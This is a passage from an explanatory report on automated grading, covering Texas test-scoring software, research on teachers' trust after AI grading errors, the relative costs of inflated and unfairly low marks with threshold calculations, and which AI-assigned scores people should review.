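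The agency also argues that the software scores as consistently as people do. In the 2024 random sample, the software matched the final human score on 87% of short answers, while pairs of human scorers matched each other on 85%. This comparison slightly favors the software, because an expert had settled some of the human disagreements beforehand.

In the same sample, students who are still learning English received average scores from the software that were within 0.04 standard deviations of their average scores from people, and if anything slightly higher. This is somewhat reassuring, but the software learned from human scores, so it could have picked up any bias the human scorers had. The comparison also leaves out answers written mainly in Spanish on the English-language test, which the software gives a zero without a human check.

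Critics object most strongly to who pays for mistakes. *STAAR rescoring issue highlights need to slow down, get testing bill right*, from the Texas teachers' association ATPE, argues that districts face an impossible choice between accepting scores they distrust and paying to contest them. The fee applies only when the score doesn't change, so an Arlington trustee was not quite right to complain that the state was "charging us to go back and change what they messed up on". But a district can't know in advance which requests will succeed.

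The state could meet much of this objection by making rescoring requests free, and it would still save money. At $50 each, rescoring all 64,489 of the 2026 requests would cost about $3.2 million, roughly a fifth of what the state says it saves each year. The number of requests would rise, perhaps steeply, but the savings would cover 300,000 or more at that price. However, free requests would not correct inflated scores, and they would make the corrections to school ratings more one-sided than they are now.

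## How do grading errors change teachers' trust in automated feedback?

A teacher who uses grading software in class can usually stop relying on it, unlike a Texas school district. In the few studies of teachers who have seen such software make mistakes, most teachers gave its scores little weight but kept using it for practice work and draft comments. None of these studies measured how much a single error reduces teachers' trust.

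Trust here means how much a teacher relies on the software's scores and comments without redoing the work. This can differ from how well the teacher speaks of the software.

Teachers are justified in relying less on an automated grader if it does worse than the alternative, which is usually marking by hand. For example, a lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan would have had good reason to ignore OpRaise's combined grader, which usually disagreed with the human markers there about the degree class. Abandoning a grader that errs less than the alternative is algorithm aversion. Justified distrust and algorithm aversion are hard to tell apart in a classroom, because the software's marks can normally be compared only with the teacher's own.

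### The experiments behind "algorithm aversion"

The term comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reports five experiments with 2,367 people in all. In the first, 361 people acted as university admissions officers. They used eight facts about real business students, such as test scores and interview quality, to predict the class percentile each had reached. A statistical model made predictions from the same facts.

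The researchers randomly divided people into four groups. One group saw the model's predictions for 15 students next to the true results. Another made its own predictions and saw the true results, a third did both, and a fourth skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether to be paid based on the model's predictions or their own for ten more students, earning $1 for each prediction within five percentiles of the true result.

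People who had seen the model's results were much less likely to bet on it, even if they had seen it predict better than they did. The same pattern appeared when people had to rank American states by number of airline passengers, and when they chose between the model's predictions and a stranger's instead of their own. Across the five experiments, 83% of those who saw both sets of predictions saw the model do better.

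People were reasonable to lose some confidence in the model. In the first experiment, people with no experience of the task guessed that the model's predictions would be within five percentiles 47% of the time, but the bonuses imply that the figure was about 18%. People were wrong, though, to switch to their own predictions, which were that close only about 14% of the time. Those who had seen both sets of predictions guessed 37% for the model and 32% for themselves.

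The effect was weaker in the airline task, where people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. In the largest experiment, some people thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right. Among them, 63% of those who hadn't seen it perform bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had.

Teachers may be more prone to lose trust in a model after seeing it err than the participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments. Participants were less willing to bet on the model against themselves than against a stranger, though Dietvorst and colleagues warn against comparing separate experiments. Participants also saw the true answers, including how far off their own predictions were. A teacher sees only that the software disagrees, and will tend to count each disagreement as the software's error. But a teacher can correct individual scores, while participants had to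 accept all of the model's predictions or none.

Later research suggests that aversion to AI is weaker and more conditional. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from experiments with 76,142 people. On average, people responded slightly less favourably to AI, by 0.21 standard deviations. They argue that this resistance depends strongly on context, is changing quickly and is often an artefact of how researchers study it.

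A second review, *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), covers more than 160 studies. According to MIT Sloan, it found that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans and the task doesn't call for personal treatment. Sales forecasts meet both conditions, but many teachers would say grading doesn't. Both reviews mainly concern whether people like AI in general, so they are only indirect evidence of how people react after seeing it make a mistake.

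People give up on software after an error partly because they assume it can't learn. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found this in seven experiments and reduced people's aversion to algorithms by highlighting that algorithms do learn. The researchers say the assumption is often wrong, but it is correct for some automated graders, such as the Texas scoring engine, so it is realistic for teachers to expect those graders to repeat a mistake.

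### What teachers do after seeing errors

Teachers can find an automated grader useful without trusting its scores. *Utility in a Fallible Tool* (Grimes and Warschauer, 2010) studied the essay scorer MY Access! in eight Californian middle schools over three years. When asked whether its scores were fair and accurate, 14 of the 41 teachers who answered agreed, 16 disagreed and 11 were neutral. Yet 34 of 41 agreed that it saved them time.

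These teachers also limited their reliance on the software in other ways. On average, its scores made up 18% of their students' grades, and about a quarter of the teachers didn't count the scores at all. Sixteen of 39 read the essays as thoroughly as they would have without the software. Many valued the software for other reasons, such as keeping students busy revising.

Teachers also abandon software for reasons unrelated to scoring. Some teachers in one of the two districts stopped using MY Access! in its fourth year, but Grimes and Warschauer attribute this to weaker support and unreliable wireless networks. They also cite a clearer case of lost trust at a university in Taiwan, where one of three teachers dropped the program after two assignments because of flaws in its scores. The three teachers had received only an hour of training, while most of the California teachers had at least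 a day.

Teachers who tried a language model in 2025 also judged its comments separately from its scores. Thirteen of the 19 volunteers in Tian and colleagues' pilot in Washington State returned a survey. In it, 57% said the feedback was clear and useful, 24% found it vague or unhelpful, and 18% called it incorrect or misleading. A marine biology teacher thought the comments were fairly accurate but the scores were inconsistent. Teachers commonly treated the output as a first draft.

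This is a small group who were willing to try the software, so teachers in general may be less forgiving. *AI as a Teaching Partner* (2025) describes similar reactions among secondary teachers, but it overlaps so closely with the Washington study that it may not be independent evidence.

A much larger experiment found that teachers' opinions of AI grading didn't match how they treated its mistakes. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10. The work deserved either 8 or 2, and teachers could work out that 5 was wrong from a list showing which of the five answers were correct. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI system had, then asked everyone for their own mark.

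| Error in the original mark | Teachers' average distance from the deserved mark: "colleague" | "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Unfairly low (5 instead of 8) | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| Inflated (5 instead of 2) | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

Teachers corrected unfairly low marks less fully when they thought an AI, rather than a person, had given them. The gap was 0.3 points after adjustment for teachers' characteristics. The small difference for inflated marks could easily be due to chance. If teachers judged a machine's errors more harshly than a person's, we would expect them to correct the AI's marks more, whether those marks were too low or too high.

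Yet these teachers were, on average, slightly unwilling to let AI grade (−1.0 on a scale from −5 to +5), and they rated the AI as less able than the colleague. Each teacher saw only one wrong mark, so the experiment doesn't show how teachers respond to repeated errors.

Greater accuracy wouldn't answer all of these teachers' objections. About three in four of those who added written reservations raised moral concerns, such as whether software could allow for a student's illness, learning difficulties or family circumstances. These teachers may want a grade to reflect more than the student's answers, even if the software reads those answers correctly.

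### When lost trust costs time

Suppose a teacher has 120 essays and needs 6 minutes to grade each one by hand. With an AI grader, the teacher checks each score in 2 minutes and spends 5 more on the fifth of the essays where the score is faulty. These figures are only illustrative, but they show how the saving depends on trust:

| What the teacher does | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Grades everything by hand | 120 × 6 | 720 minutes |
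| Checks every AI score and fixes the faulty ones | (120 × 2) + (24 × 5) | 360 minutes |
| Regrades everything and still reads the AI's output | 120 × (6 + 1) | 840 minutes |

The AI grader saves six hours if the teacher trusts it enough to check its scores quickly. If the teacher regrades everything, the work takes two hours longer than it would without the grader, even though the error rate is the same.

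If a share f of the scores is faulty, checking and fixing takes 120 × (2 + 5f) minutes. Errors alone would wipe out the time saved only if f reached 80%, which brings the total to 720 minutes. A teacher who partly distrusts the scores, and so fully regrades some essays and checks the rest as before, still saves time as long as fewer than three-quarters are regraded.

A teacher can avoid the extra two hours by dropping the software, unless the school requires it or students are expecting its comments. But then the teacher has wasted most of the time spent learning it and writing rubrics for it. A maths teacher in Tian and colleagues' study said the time saving was great only if the comments matched what the teacher would have written: "Otherwise I have to re-do it anyway."

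The 2-minute check is the weakest assumption. Copeland (2026), in *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback*, gives the example of a class of 50 writing 1,500-word economics essays. At an ordinary reading speed of about 250 words a minute, reading one essay takes 6 minutes. A 2-minute check would be a skim, and a teacher could reasonably insist on reading the whole essay, which would lose most of the time saved.

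### Which errors do teachers notice?

Teachers most easily notice errors they can see without rereading the work. In the Washington study, the platform scored some students out of 20 on an assignment worth 10. It also took marks off for things not in the rubric and applied standards beyond the students' level. Some students got glowing comments with low scores.

Erratic changes in a score are also easy to see. One of the Californian students had accidentally left the word "So" at the end of an essay. When he deleted it, his scores fell from 4s to 3s, and he wanted to put it back. His teacher had to explain that the word made no sense there.

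An inflated score with a plausible comment is much harder to spot, because the teacher has to read the essay to find the problem. Some teachers notice when an AI grader is lenient to a whole class. One Californian teacher hid the scores from honours students because they could get the top score of 6 on a first draft and then had no reason to revise.

Teachers learn of other errors through complaints, most of which are about low scores. In the Washington study, students asked an English teacher whether a low grade was accurate when the comments were so positive. A teacher who hears only such complaints will think the grader is harsher than it is, even if it inflates as many scores as it unfairly lowers.

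Complaints can also make a grader look less accurate than it is, because students are often wrong about their marks. Nearly all of the students who appealed on the Illinois exam were wrong. A teacher who counted every appeal as an error would trust the grader far less than its accuracy warranted. Re-marking the work before judging the grader avoids this, though it takes time.

Students may complain more readily about software than about a teacher. Steven Swanson, an engineering teacher who built his own grading assistant, writes that students will tell him the AI is wrong when they wouldn't tell him that he is. Most of the errors they report are points lost because a screenshot cut off part of the work or the writing was too faint to read. He looks at the work and gives the points back.

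### A teacher's standing with the class

When an automated comment is wrong, the student may conclude that the teacher never read the work. Suppose a comment sent in the teacher's name criticises an essay for having no counterargument, and the student points to one on the second page. The teacher can correct the grade, but the student now has a reason to doubt later comments, including those the teacher writes personally.

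None of these studies measured how much a class's opinion of its teacher falls after such a mistake, but some evidence suggests that students care who reads their work. When a science teacher in the Washington study asked students whether AI could grade everything, they all said no because they wanted the teacher to see their jokes and emotions, though the teacher thought the AI's feedback was better. In *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (2026), some students accepted automated grading for practice but wanted a person to verify real grades.

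Grimes and Warschauer noticed that teachers often urged students to aim for a high score from the software, which implied that the teachers trusted it. This became awkward when a student challenged a score and the teacher had to explain that the program sometimes made obvious mistakes.

Telling students in advance that software drafted the comments should protect the teacher from some of this, because a wrong comment then doesn't reveal that the teacher passed off the software's work as their own. It may also change how students explain the mistake. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), one participant attributed an AI's grading mistake to the limits of its memory, while another attributed a human tutor's to ordinary fallibility. These are only two remarks, and disclosure may also have drawbacks, since OpRaise's focus groups disagreed about the AI's comments once they knew the source.

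Swanson's decision to limit his grading software began with an accurate comment. As he explains in *I Built an AI Grading Tool* (Swanson, 2026), published by the education news site EdSurge, he started building it after two days of field trips in 2024 left him with about 450 ungraded assignments. Eventually, it could return a grade and comment to a student before he had seen either. Then a student told him that an encouraging comment, which the student thought Swanson had written, had motivated him to redo an assignment.

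In April 2026 Swanson stopped the software from returning grades automatically. It still drafts every grade and comment, but he now reviews them on a dashboard, where he can edit, reject or return them. He objected that students were receiving grades and comments presented as a teacher's judgement when the teacher hadn't made one. He didn't lose trust in the software's accuracy.

This is one teacher's account of software he built himself, so it can't show how common his reaction is. But it suggests that a lower error rate wouldn't persuade every teacher to return grades without checking them.

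### Can lost trust be repaired?

A remedy should match teachers' reliance on the grader to how good it is, which sometimes means reducing that reliance. A training programme that makes teachers more enthusiastic therefore isn't necessarily a success. In the Californian study, teachers in the district with more classroom support liked the software more and based more of their grades on it, but the researchers didn't test whether its scores were good enough to justify this.

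Stating error rates could prevent disappointment, since people expect far too much of software. In the largest of Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, people who hadn't seen the model perform expected it to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it ranked only 6 correctly. Still, a published figure may not change behaviour much. Hsu and colleagues cite research by Yin and colleagues showing that trust depends more on people's own experience of a system than on its stated accuracy.

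A warning can make people more alert to AI errors. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes an experiment in which people classified samples with the help of a flawed AI. Of those who had received information about its errors, 93% said they had noticed some, compared with 82% of the others. The participants weren't teachers, and noticing more errors could lower trust as easily as restore it. Separate error rates for unfairly low and inflated scores would be more useful to a teacher than overall accuracy, because they show which scores to doubt.

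An explanation of a score can help teachers find a fault quickly, for instance by showing that the software took off marks for something outside the rubric. Explaining why a system errs can also restore trust, according to a 2003 study by Dzindolet and colleagues, cited in *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* But Hsu and colleagues note that the explanations in that study could raise trust more than the system deserved. A language model's stated reason may also have little to do with the score, as the Washington teachers found when good comments came with poor marks.

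Researchers at the University of Queensland, Yale and Curtin University have designed an experiment on how explanations affect teachers' use of AI grades, registered as *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading* (2025). It was still listed as in development when the registry entry was last updated in October 2025.

**Letting teachers adjust scores** has the most direct experimental support, though the experiments didn't study teachers. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that people were more willing to use an imperfect forecasting algorithm if they could modify its output, even slightly. Such changes can easily make a forecast worse, because the algorithm is usually more accurate than the person. A teacher's changes to an essay score are more likely to improve it, given how poorly current automated graders score essays.

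Adjusting scores one at a time also uses up the time the software saves. If the software scores the whole class too low, applying one correction to every score would be quicker. If it also applied the teacher's corrections to later essays, teachers could no longer reasonably object that it never learns.

Accuracy varies so much between classes and tasks that a teacher can learn more from testing the software on their own students' essays than from the developer's figures. The teacher could mark a sample before looking at the software's scores, then count how many of those scores were too low and how many too high. These essays need marking anyway, so the only extra work is the comparison.

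A small trial can be enough to decide whether the software is worth using. If 6 of 30 scores are faulty, the true error rate could plausibly be between about 8% and 39%. In the time budget above, checking and fixing all 120 essays would take between 288 and 474 minutes, well below the 720 needed to grade them by hand. But the trial would be too small to show whether the software's scores are unfair to particular groups of students.

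However, a trial also shows the teacher the software's mistakes. In the 2015 experiments, seeing a model's mistakes made people less willing to use it, even when they had also seen that their own errors were larger. Two precautions might help, although none of these studies tested them with teachers. A colleague could mark the same sample, so that the teacher sees how often two people disagree. The teacher could also decide beforehand what result would be good enough, for example that the software disagrees with the teacher no more often than the colleague does.

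## Which error is worse, in practice work and in exams?

A teacher who can't eliminate both kinds of error has to decide which to accept. For practice work, Li and colleagues advise reducing inflated marks first, because those marks leave misconceptions in place. For exams, Grabowski (2026), in *Towards Fully Automated Exam Grading*, argues that the harmful error is taking away points a student has earned. These positions are compatible because the same mistake has different consequences in each setting, but both have exceptions.

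### Practice work

Li and colleagues give two reasons for their advice besides the lasting misconceptions. Unfairly low marks are easier to deal with, because the remedy is to have students reflect on their answers, which is good practice anyway, whereas students are not in the habit of doubting a "right" mark. Students also mind unfairly low marks less on homework than on exams, so teachers can grade homework more strictly.

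The advice applies to courses where the main aim is to master the material. If curiosity or motivation matters more, Li and colleagues suggest measuring the effects of both errors before choosing.

Students notice some errors more easily than others. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), a trial of language-model feedback on a mock statistics exam, gives the example of a student who enters €0.30 instead of 30 cents and gets no credit. This is frustrating, but most students would soon realise that they were right. They would be much less likely to notice when a fluent explanation gets a statistical concept wrong.

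But one can argue that students learn from feedback only if they keep using it, and unfair "wrong" marks may make them stop. Seven of the 22 interviewees in the study by Hsu and colleagues said they were dissatisfied with the homework questions because of such marks and the extra work of learning to satisfy the grader. However, another seven praised the immediate feedback and model answers, and six liked having unlimited attempts.

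Azad and colleagues report that when the course first used the grader, students could skip its questions and earn the week's homework points elsewhere. None of the Illinois papers reports how many students did this, or whether unfairly low marks were the reason. Teachers can stop using a grader too, as one in Taiwan did after two assignments. If unfairly low marks often led students or teachers to stop using a grader, that could outweigh the harm from inflated marks, but none of these studies measured how often this happened.

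### The Illinois instructor's choice

Hsu and colleagues report that the instructor of the Illinois course tuned the grader to err towards inflated marks, because unfairly low ones seemed more harmful to the course. This is the opposite of what Li and colleagues recommend. The staff had chosen this type of grader partly because its error rates were easy to adjust. On the earlier exam, Azad and colleagues had also accepted some inflated marks to avoid unrest among students.

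Li and colleagues treat the choice as a warning about intuition. Students' anger at unfairly low marks was easy to see, while the harm from inflated marks went unnoticed. (Their paper actually states that the instructors chose "to reduce FPs", meaning inflated marks. This appears to be a slip, since the same sentence calls the choice the opposite of the paper's own advice.)

The course's other policies make the lenient setting look like an even weaker choice. Staff re-marked every rejected exam answer but never took back undeserved points, so a stricter grader would have left fewer wrong scores on the exams, though it would have meant more re-marking. It would probably also have helped students learn from the homework. The lenient setting did protect morale, because students didn't know that staff re-marked rejected answers.

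### Exams

Most courses don't re-mark every rejected answer, so a student given an unfairly low exam mark may never get the lost points back. Grabowski calls this the harmful error and describes an inflated mark as "at worst, lenient". He tested a way to reduce unfairly low marks by allowing more inflated ones, using exams from Offenburg University in Germany. Students solved problems on paper, then recorded each answer as a single capital letter in a printed table. The software only had to read the letters, so its errors came from misreading handwriting, not from misjudging what a student meant.

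The test covered 61 exams with 3,141 answers. In the plain setting, a model saw only an image of the page. In the other setting, the prompt also contained the correct letters as a hint, which made the model more likely to read an unclear letter as the right one. The hint had very different side effects on different models:

| Model | Unfairly low marks: plain → hint | Inflated marks: plain → hint | Unfairly low marks avoided per inflated mark added |
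|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 52 → 14 | 1 → 11 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 137 → 37 | 4 → 32 | 3.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 144 → 27 | 5 → 80 | 1.6 |
| Grok 4.3 | 239 → 39 | 1 → 193 | 1.0 |

Grabowski then converted Gemini's marks into grades. With the hint, 54 exams got the grade they deserved, 3 got a worse one and 4 got a better one. In the plain setting, 49 got the grade they deserved, 12 got a worse one and none got a better one. These figures are only a rough guide, because the exams came from several courses and Grabowski applied one assumed grading table to all of them.

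Gemini's hint setting is better even if the two errors are equally bad, since it produced 25 wrong marks instead of 53 and 7 wrong grades instead of 12. With the hint, Grok gave credit to about a quarter of all wrong answers. If inflated marks were merely lenient and did no harm, the hint would still be a clear improvement on Grok's plain setting. But Grabowski prefers Gemini because it keeps both errors rare, so in practice he does give inflated marks some weight.

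Grabowski also relies on students to catch the remaining unfair marks. Each student would get the marked exam by email and reply only if a mistake had made the grade worse. He expects all three students with worse grades to complain, but he didn't test this. A misread letter is easier to spot than a misjudged explanation, so these students might recognize grading errors better than the Illinois students, whose appeals were nearly all mistaken.

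Students can report a grading error only if they check the grading, however. On a chemistry exam at ETH Zurich, only about a third of students took the chance to inspect it (Cvengros and Kortemeyer, 2025, *Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence*). Azad and colleagues warn that relying on students to report errors rewards those who are "noisier".

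Leniency can also hurt other people, such as an applicant who loses a scholarship to someone with an inflated score. Some qualifications also assure the public that the holder is safe to do a job. If a nursing exam tests whether students can calculate a drug dose, a student who passes because of an inflated mark may later harm a patient, while a student who fails unfairly can usually retake the exam.

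Grabowski's view is therefore most convincing for ordinary course exams, where students don't compete for places and nobody's safety depends on the result.

### Turning costs into a threshold

Once someone has put a cost on each error, a short calculation gives the decision threshold. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) sets out the principle of choosing the option with the lower expected cost. Let p be the estimated probability that an answer is correct, C_FP the cost of an inflated mark and C_FN the cost of an unfairly low one. Assume that correct marks have zero cost and that no person checks the result.

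- If the grader gives credit, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP.
- If it withholds credit, it is wrong with probability p, so the expected cost is p × C_FN.
- Giving credit is better when (1 − p) × C_FP is less than p × C_FN, which rearranges to p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) uses the same threshold. Equal costs put it at 0.5. The table shows two sets of invented costs, along with what they imply for an answer that has an even chance of being correct:

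| | C_FN | C_FP | Threshold | Expected cost of giving credit at p = 0.5 | Expected cost of withholding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam | 10 | 4 | 0.29 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Practice work | 2 | 5 | 0.71 | 2.5 | 1.0 |

The same answer would get credit on the exam but not on the homework. Students may find this odd, so a teacher who uses two thresholds should explain why. Only the ratio of the costs matters, so costs of 100 and 40 would give the same exam threshold as 10 and 4.

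If C_FP were zero in this formula, the threshold would be zero too, and the grader should give credit to any answer with the slightest chance of being right. Anyone who thinks an exam is worth holding must therefore treat an inflated mark as at least somewhat harmful.

The rule works only if the estimates are accurate, so that about 70% of the answers with an estimate of 0.7 are correct. The estimates can be wrong when a question is easier or harder than the ones used to build the grader. Suppose half of the answers in the original data were correct, but nine in ten students get a new question right. If the grader gives an answer to the new question an estimate of 0.5, Elkan's method for adjusting probabilities raises it to 0.9, which moves the answer from below the practice threshold to above it. This assumes that correct answers to the old and new questions look alike to the grader, and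 that wrong ones do too.

Many language-model graders return a mark without a usable probability, but a teacher can still apply the same reasoning by counting each type of error a setting makes on a sample of marked work, multiplying each count by its cost and adding the results. With the exam costs above, the total for Grok in Grabowski's test is 2,394 in the plain setting and 1,162 with the hint, so the hint is better. With the practice costs, the totals are 483 and 1,043, so the plain setting is better.

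### Who should set the costs?

No experiment alone can determine how bad each error is, because that depends on what people value. In the Illinois learning experiment's interviews, for example, an inflated mark lowered the chance of a later correct answer by 11.5 percentage points, and an unfairly low mark lowered it by 5.4 (not statistically significant). If these drops are used to measure how bad each error is, the threshold is 0.68. In the survey, the drops were 20.9 points for an inflated mark and 30.7 for an unfairly low one, which gives a lenient threshold of 0.41.

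Li and colleagues recommend strictness anyway, because the loss after unfairly low marks was mostly in wording, not understanding. If a teacher considers that loss half as serious as a misunderstanding, the survey threshold rises to 0.58. All these thresholds are rough because the experiment was small.

The risk that students give up can matter just as much. Suppose each unfairly low mark on practice work has a 2% chance of making a student quit, and that losing a student has a cost of 200 on the scale used above. This adds 4 to C_FN, raising it from 2 to 6, and the practice threshold falls from 0.71 to 0.45. Much of the disagreement about practice work therefore depends on how likely a low mark is to make a student quit, which nobody has measured.

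Students shouldn't be the only ones to decide how bad each type of error is. A student who thinks only of their own exam score would count an inflated mark as a gain, and by that standard the best policy would be to give everyone credit. Developers are also poorly placed to decide, because the complaints they hear are mostly about low scores.

Teachers can reasonably set the costs of errors in practice work, after asking students how they react to unfair marks. For an exam, the body that awards the qualification should set them, because it answers both to candidates and to the people who rely on the result. It should publish its reasons before the exam. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a paper on software that reads financial documents, similarly recommends either estimating the costs or setting them through a documented policy process.

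### Where the simple rule falls short

**Errors can harm some groups more than others.** The formula adds up harms but ignores who suffers them, so a threshold with low total harm can still be unfair to one group. *Algorithmic drift in generative adaptive learning* (2026) reports a test of three language-model graders on 40 correct and 20 incorrect short answers, mostly in science. Each answer appeared once in standard English and once in the style of a second-language writer. In two cases, a grader accepted a correct answer in standard English but rejected the second-language version, and the reverse never happened.

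Two cases are too few to establish a pattern. However, the two graders that made no such errors were also less confident about the second-language version, one on 98% of the items and the other on 62%. A higher threshold could cause them to reject some of those answers. A strict setting for practice work might therefore harm students writing in a second language most, and a teacher should check for this before adopting one.

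Partial credit needs a different calculation. Let C_FN be the cost of each point too few and C_FP the cost of each point too many. The score that minimizes expected cost is the lowest one for which the probability that the student deserves that score or less is at least C_FN / (C_FN + C_FP). With the costs above, this fraction is 0.71 for the exam and 0.29 for practice work.

Suppose a grader estimates that an answer to a two-point question has a 20% chance of deserving 0 points, a 40% chance of deserving 1 and a 40% chance of deserving 2. The chance that it deserves 1 or less is 60%, which is high enough to give it 1 point in practice work but not on the exam, where it should get 2.

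**Small errors can add up.** If a grader is off by a quarter of a point on each of 46 questions, the errors typically add up to about 1.7 points when their directions are random, and to 11.5 when they all go in the same direction. Cvengros and Kortemeyer compared marks from OpenAI's o4-mini, a model from April 2025, with teaching assistants' marks for 296 students on the ETH Zurich exam, which had 46 parts worth 60 points in total. The model's marks averaged 0.08 points lower per part, or about 3.7 points per student. Some of this gap arose because the assistants were generous, often giving partial credit for a serious attempt.

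One way to protect students from unfairly low AI scores is to accept the model's score only when it gives full marks, and have people mark everything else. The accepted scores can't be too low, because full marks are the maximum. But they covered only 27% of the answers, and a fifth of the accepted scores were too high. In one case, the model gave full marks to a chemical equation whose electric charges didn't balance. Even if people marked the rest perfectly, the average student would still get about 1.5 points too many.

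**A pass mark makes some errors matter far more than others.** With the hint, Gemini gave 14 unfairly low marks across 8 exams, but only 3 of those exams got a worse grade. Lowering the threshold for students near a boundary, where an unfair mark does the most harm, could mean that two students get different marks for the same answer.

Applying the cost rule to the final result is fairer. If an undeserved pass costs 20 and an undeserved fail costs 2, as they might for the nursing exam, a student should pass only if the probability that they deserve to is above 20 / 22, or 0.91. A student with an 85% chance of deserving to pass would fail. Elkan similarly argues that a bank can reasonably refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. But a refused customer can usually pay another way, whereas failing a student who probably deserves to pass is hard to defend unless they can soon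 retake the exam.

**Some people would object to adding up the costs at all.** A student who answers correctly has earned the credit. On this view, withholding it wrongs the student, and fewer inflated scores elsewhere can't make up for that, even if total errors fall. This explains why many people feel that an unfairly low score differs in kind from an inflated one, even when each is off by one point.

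A total ban on unfairly low scores isn't workable, because human graders give them too, and software could avoid them completely only by giving everyone full marks. Where students compete for places, a student who loses one to someone with an inflated score also has a claim to the place they earned.

A more practical version sets a limit on unfairly low scores first, then reduces inflated ones as far as the limit allows. For a right-or-wrong grader, this means using the highest threshold that keeps the false negative rate within the limit. Cvengros and Kortemeyer suggest a similar rule for partial credit, in which at most 1% to 5% of the accepted scores can be more than a quarter of a point too low. The limit should apply separately to groups such as second-language writers, since a low overall rate can hide a high one for a small group. Some students will still lose credit they earned, so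 this approach should include a free and easy way for them to get it back.

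## Which scores should a person check?

On an exam, people should read the answers that the AI grader scored with low confidence, a random sample of those it scored with high confidence, and all the work of students close to the pass mark. On homework, checking individual marks is rarely worth the time, and regularly checking a random sample is more useful. This reasoning starts from the cost rule and adds the time a person spends checking.

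### When is a check worth the time?

Let R be the cost of having a person check one mark, on the same scale as C_FN (the cost of an unfairly low mark) and C_FP (the cost of an inflated one). Assume for now that the checker never makes a mistake, so a check costs R and leaves no error behind. Take an answer that has probability p of being correct:

- If the grader would withhold credit, leaving its mark alone has an expected cost of p × C_FN. A check is cheaper when R < p × C_FN, which rearranges to p > R / C_FN.
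- If the grader would give credit, leaving its mark alone has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP. A check is cheaper when R < (1 − p) × C_FP, which rearranges to p < 1 − R / C_FP.

A check is worthwhile only if it beats both alternatives, which requires p to lie between R / C_FN and 1 − R / C_FP. With R = 1 and the invented exam costs used earlier (C_FN = 10, C_FP = 4), that range is 1/10 = 0.10 to 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. With the practice costs (C_FN = 2, C_FP = 5), it is 1/2 = 0.50 to 1 − 1/5 = 0.80.

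The two kinds of mark therefore need different levels of certainty. On the exam, a "wrong" mark should stand only if the grader is at least 90% sure, while 75% is enough for a "right" mark. On homework, the thresholds are 50% for a "wrong" mark and 80% for a "right" one. A system that applies one confidence cutoff to every mark will send a person too many marks of one kind or too few of the other.

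Real checkers miss things. Suppose a checker catches a share d of the machine's errors and never spoils a correct mark. If the grader would withhold credit, a check lowers the expected cost from p × C_FN to (1 − d) × p × C_FN, a saving of d × p × C_FN. The check pays when this saving exceeds R, so when p > (R / d) / C_FN. The same step on the other side gives p < 1 − (R / d) / C_FP. A checker who misses errors is thus equivalent to a perfect one who costs more, with R / d in place of R. If checkers miss half of the errors, R / d is 2:

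| | Perfect checker | Checker who misses half of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Exam | 0.10 to 0.75 | 0.20 to 0.50 |
| Practice work | 0.50 to 0.80 | No band |

Practice answers have no band because the lower limit would be 2/2 = 1, which is above the upper limit of 1 − 2/5 = 0.60. In general, a band exists only if (R / d) × (1 / C_FN + 1 / C_FP) is less than 1. With these costs, checkers must catch more than 35% of the errors for any exam answer to be worth checking, and more than 70% for any homework answer.

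### Does the grader know when it is unsure?

Selective grading lets the machine's mark stand where its confidence is high and sends the other answers to a person. Coverage is the share of answers that the machine marks alone. Schneider and colleagues aim for the highest coverage that keeps errors under a set limit. They consider wrongly failing 10% of correct answers far above any acceptable limit.

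For a teacher to use the grader's confidence to choose which marks to check, that confidence has to be calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the grader is right. It also has to be higher for marks that are right than for marks that are wrong. A grader that is right three times in four and reports 75% confidence in every mark is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a teacher choose which marks to check.

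Language models do poorly on both counts. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open-weight models on three sets of science answers, where each mark was a yes or no on one point of the rubric. It measured confidence by asking the model to rate its certainty from 1 to 10, by running the model five times and counting votes, and by reading the probability the model assigned to the word "yes" or "no". Asking worked best, but stated confidence still differed from actual accuracy by an average of 17 percentage points, compared with 23 for voting and 24 for word probabilities.

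The practical question is how many marks a school could accept without a person if it wanted 90% of them to be right. For the four larger models, the averages were:

| Answers | Accuracy of all marks | Coverage: asking | Coverage: voting | Coverage: word probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long chemistry answers | about 75% | 3.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Short science answers | about 78% | 31.0% | 0.4% | 19.8% |
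| Short electronics answers | about 73% | 16.6% | 0.1% | 1.2% |

Voting failed because the models usually gave the same mark on every run, even when it was wrong. All five runs matched 89.5% of the time, but only about 74% of the marks were right, so at most about 83% of the unanimous marks could have been right. Repeating the question would reveal even less with a model like Gemini 3 Flash, which gave university essays the same mark 99% of the time. *Towards Reliable LLM Grading Through Self-Consistency and Selective Human Review* (2026) describes a larger version, in which three models scored each answer 20 times and simulated human graders re-marked the answers with unstable scores. More runs can separate slightly unstable marks from very unstable ones, but they can't expose a mistake that the model makes every time.

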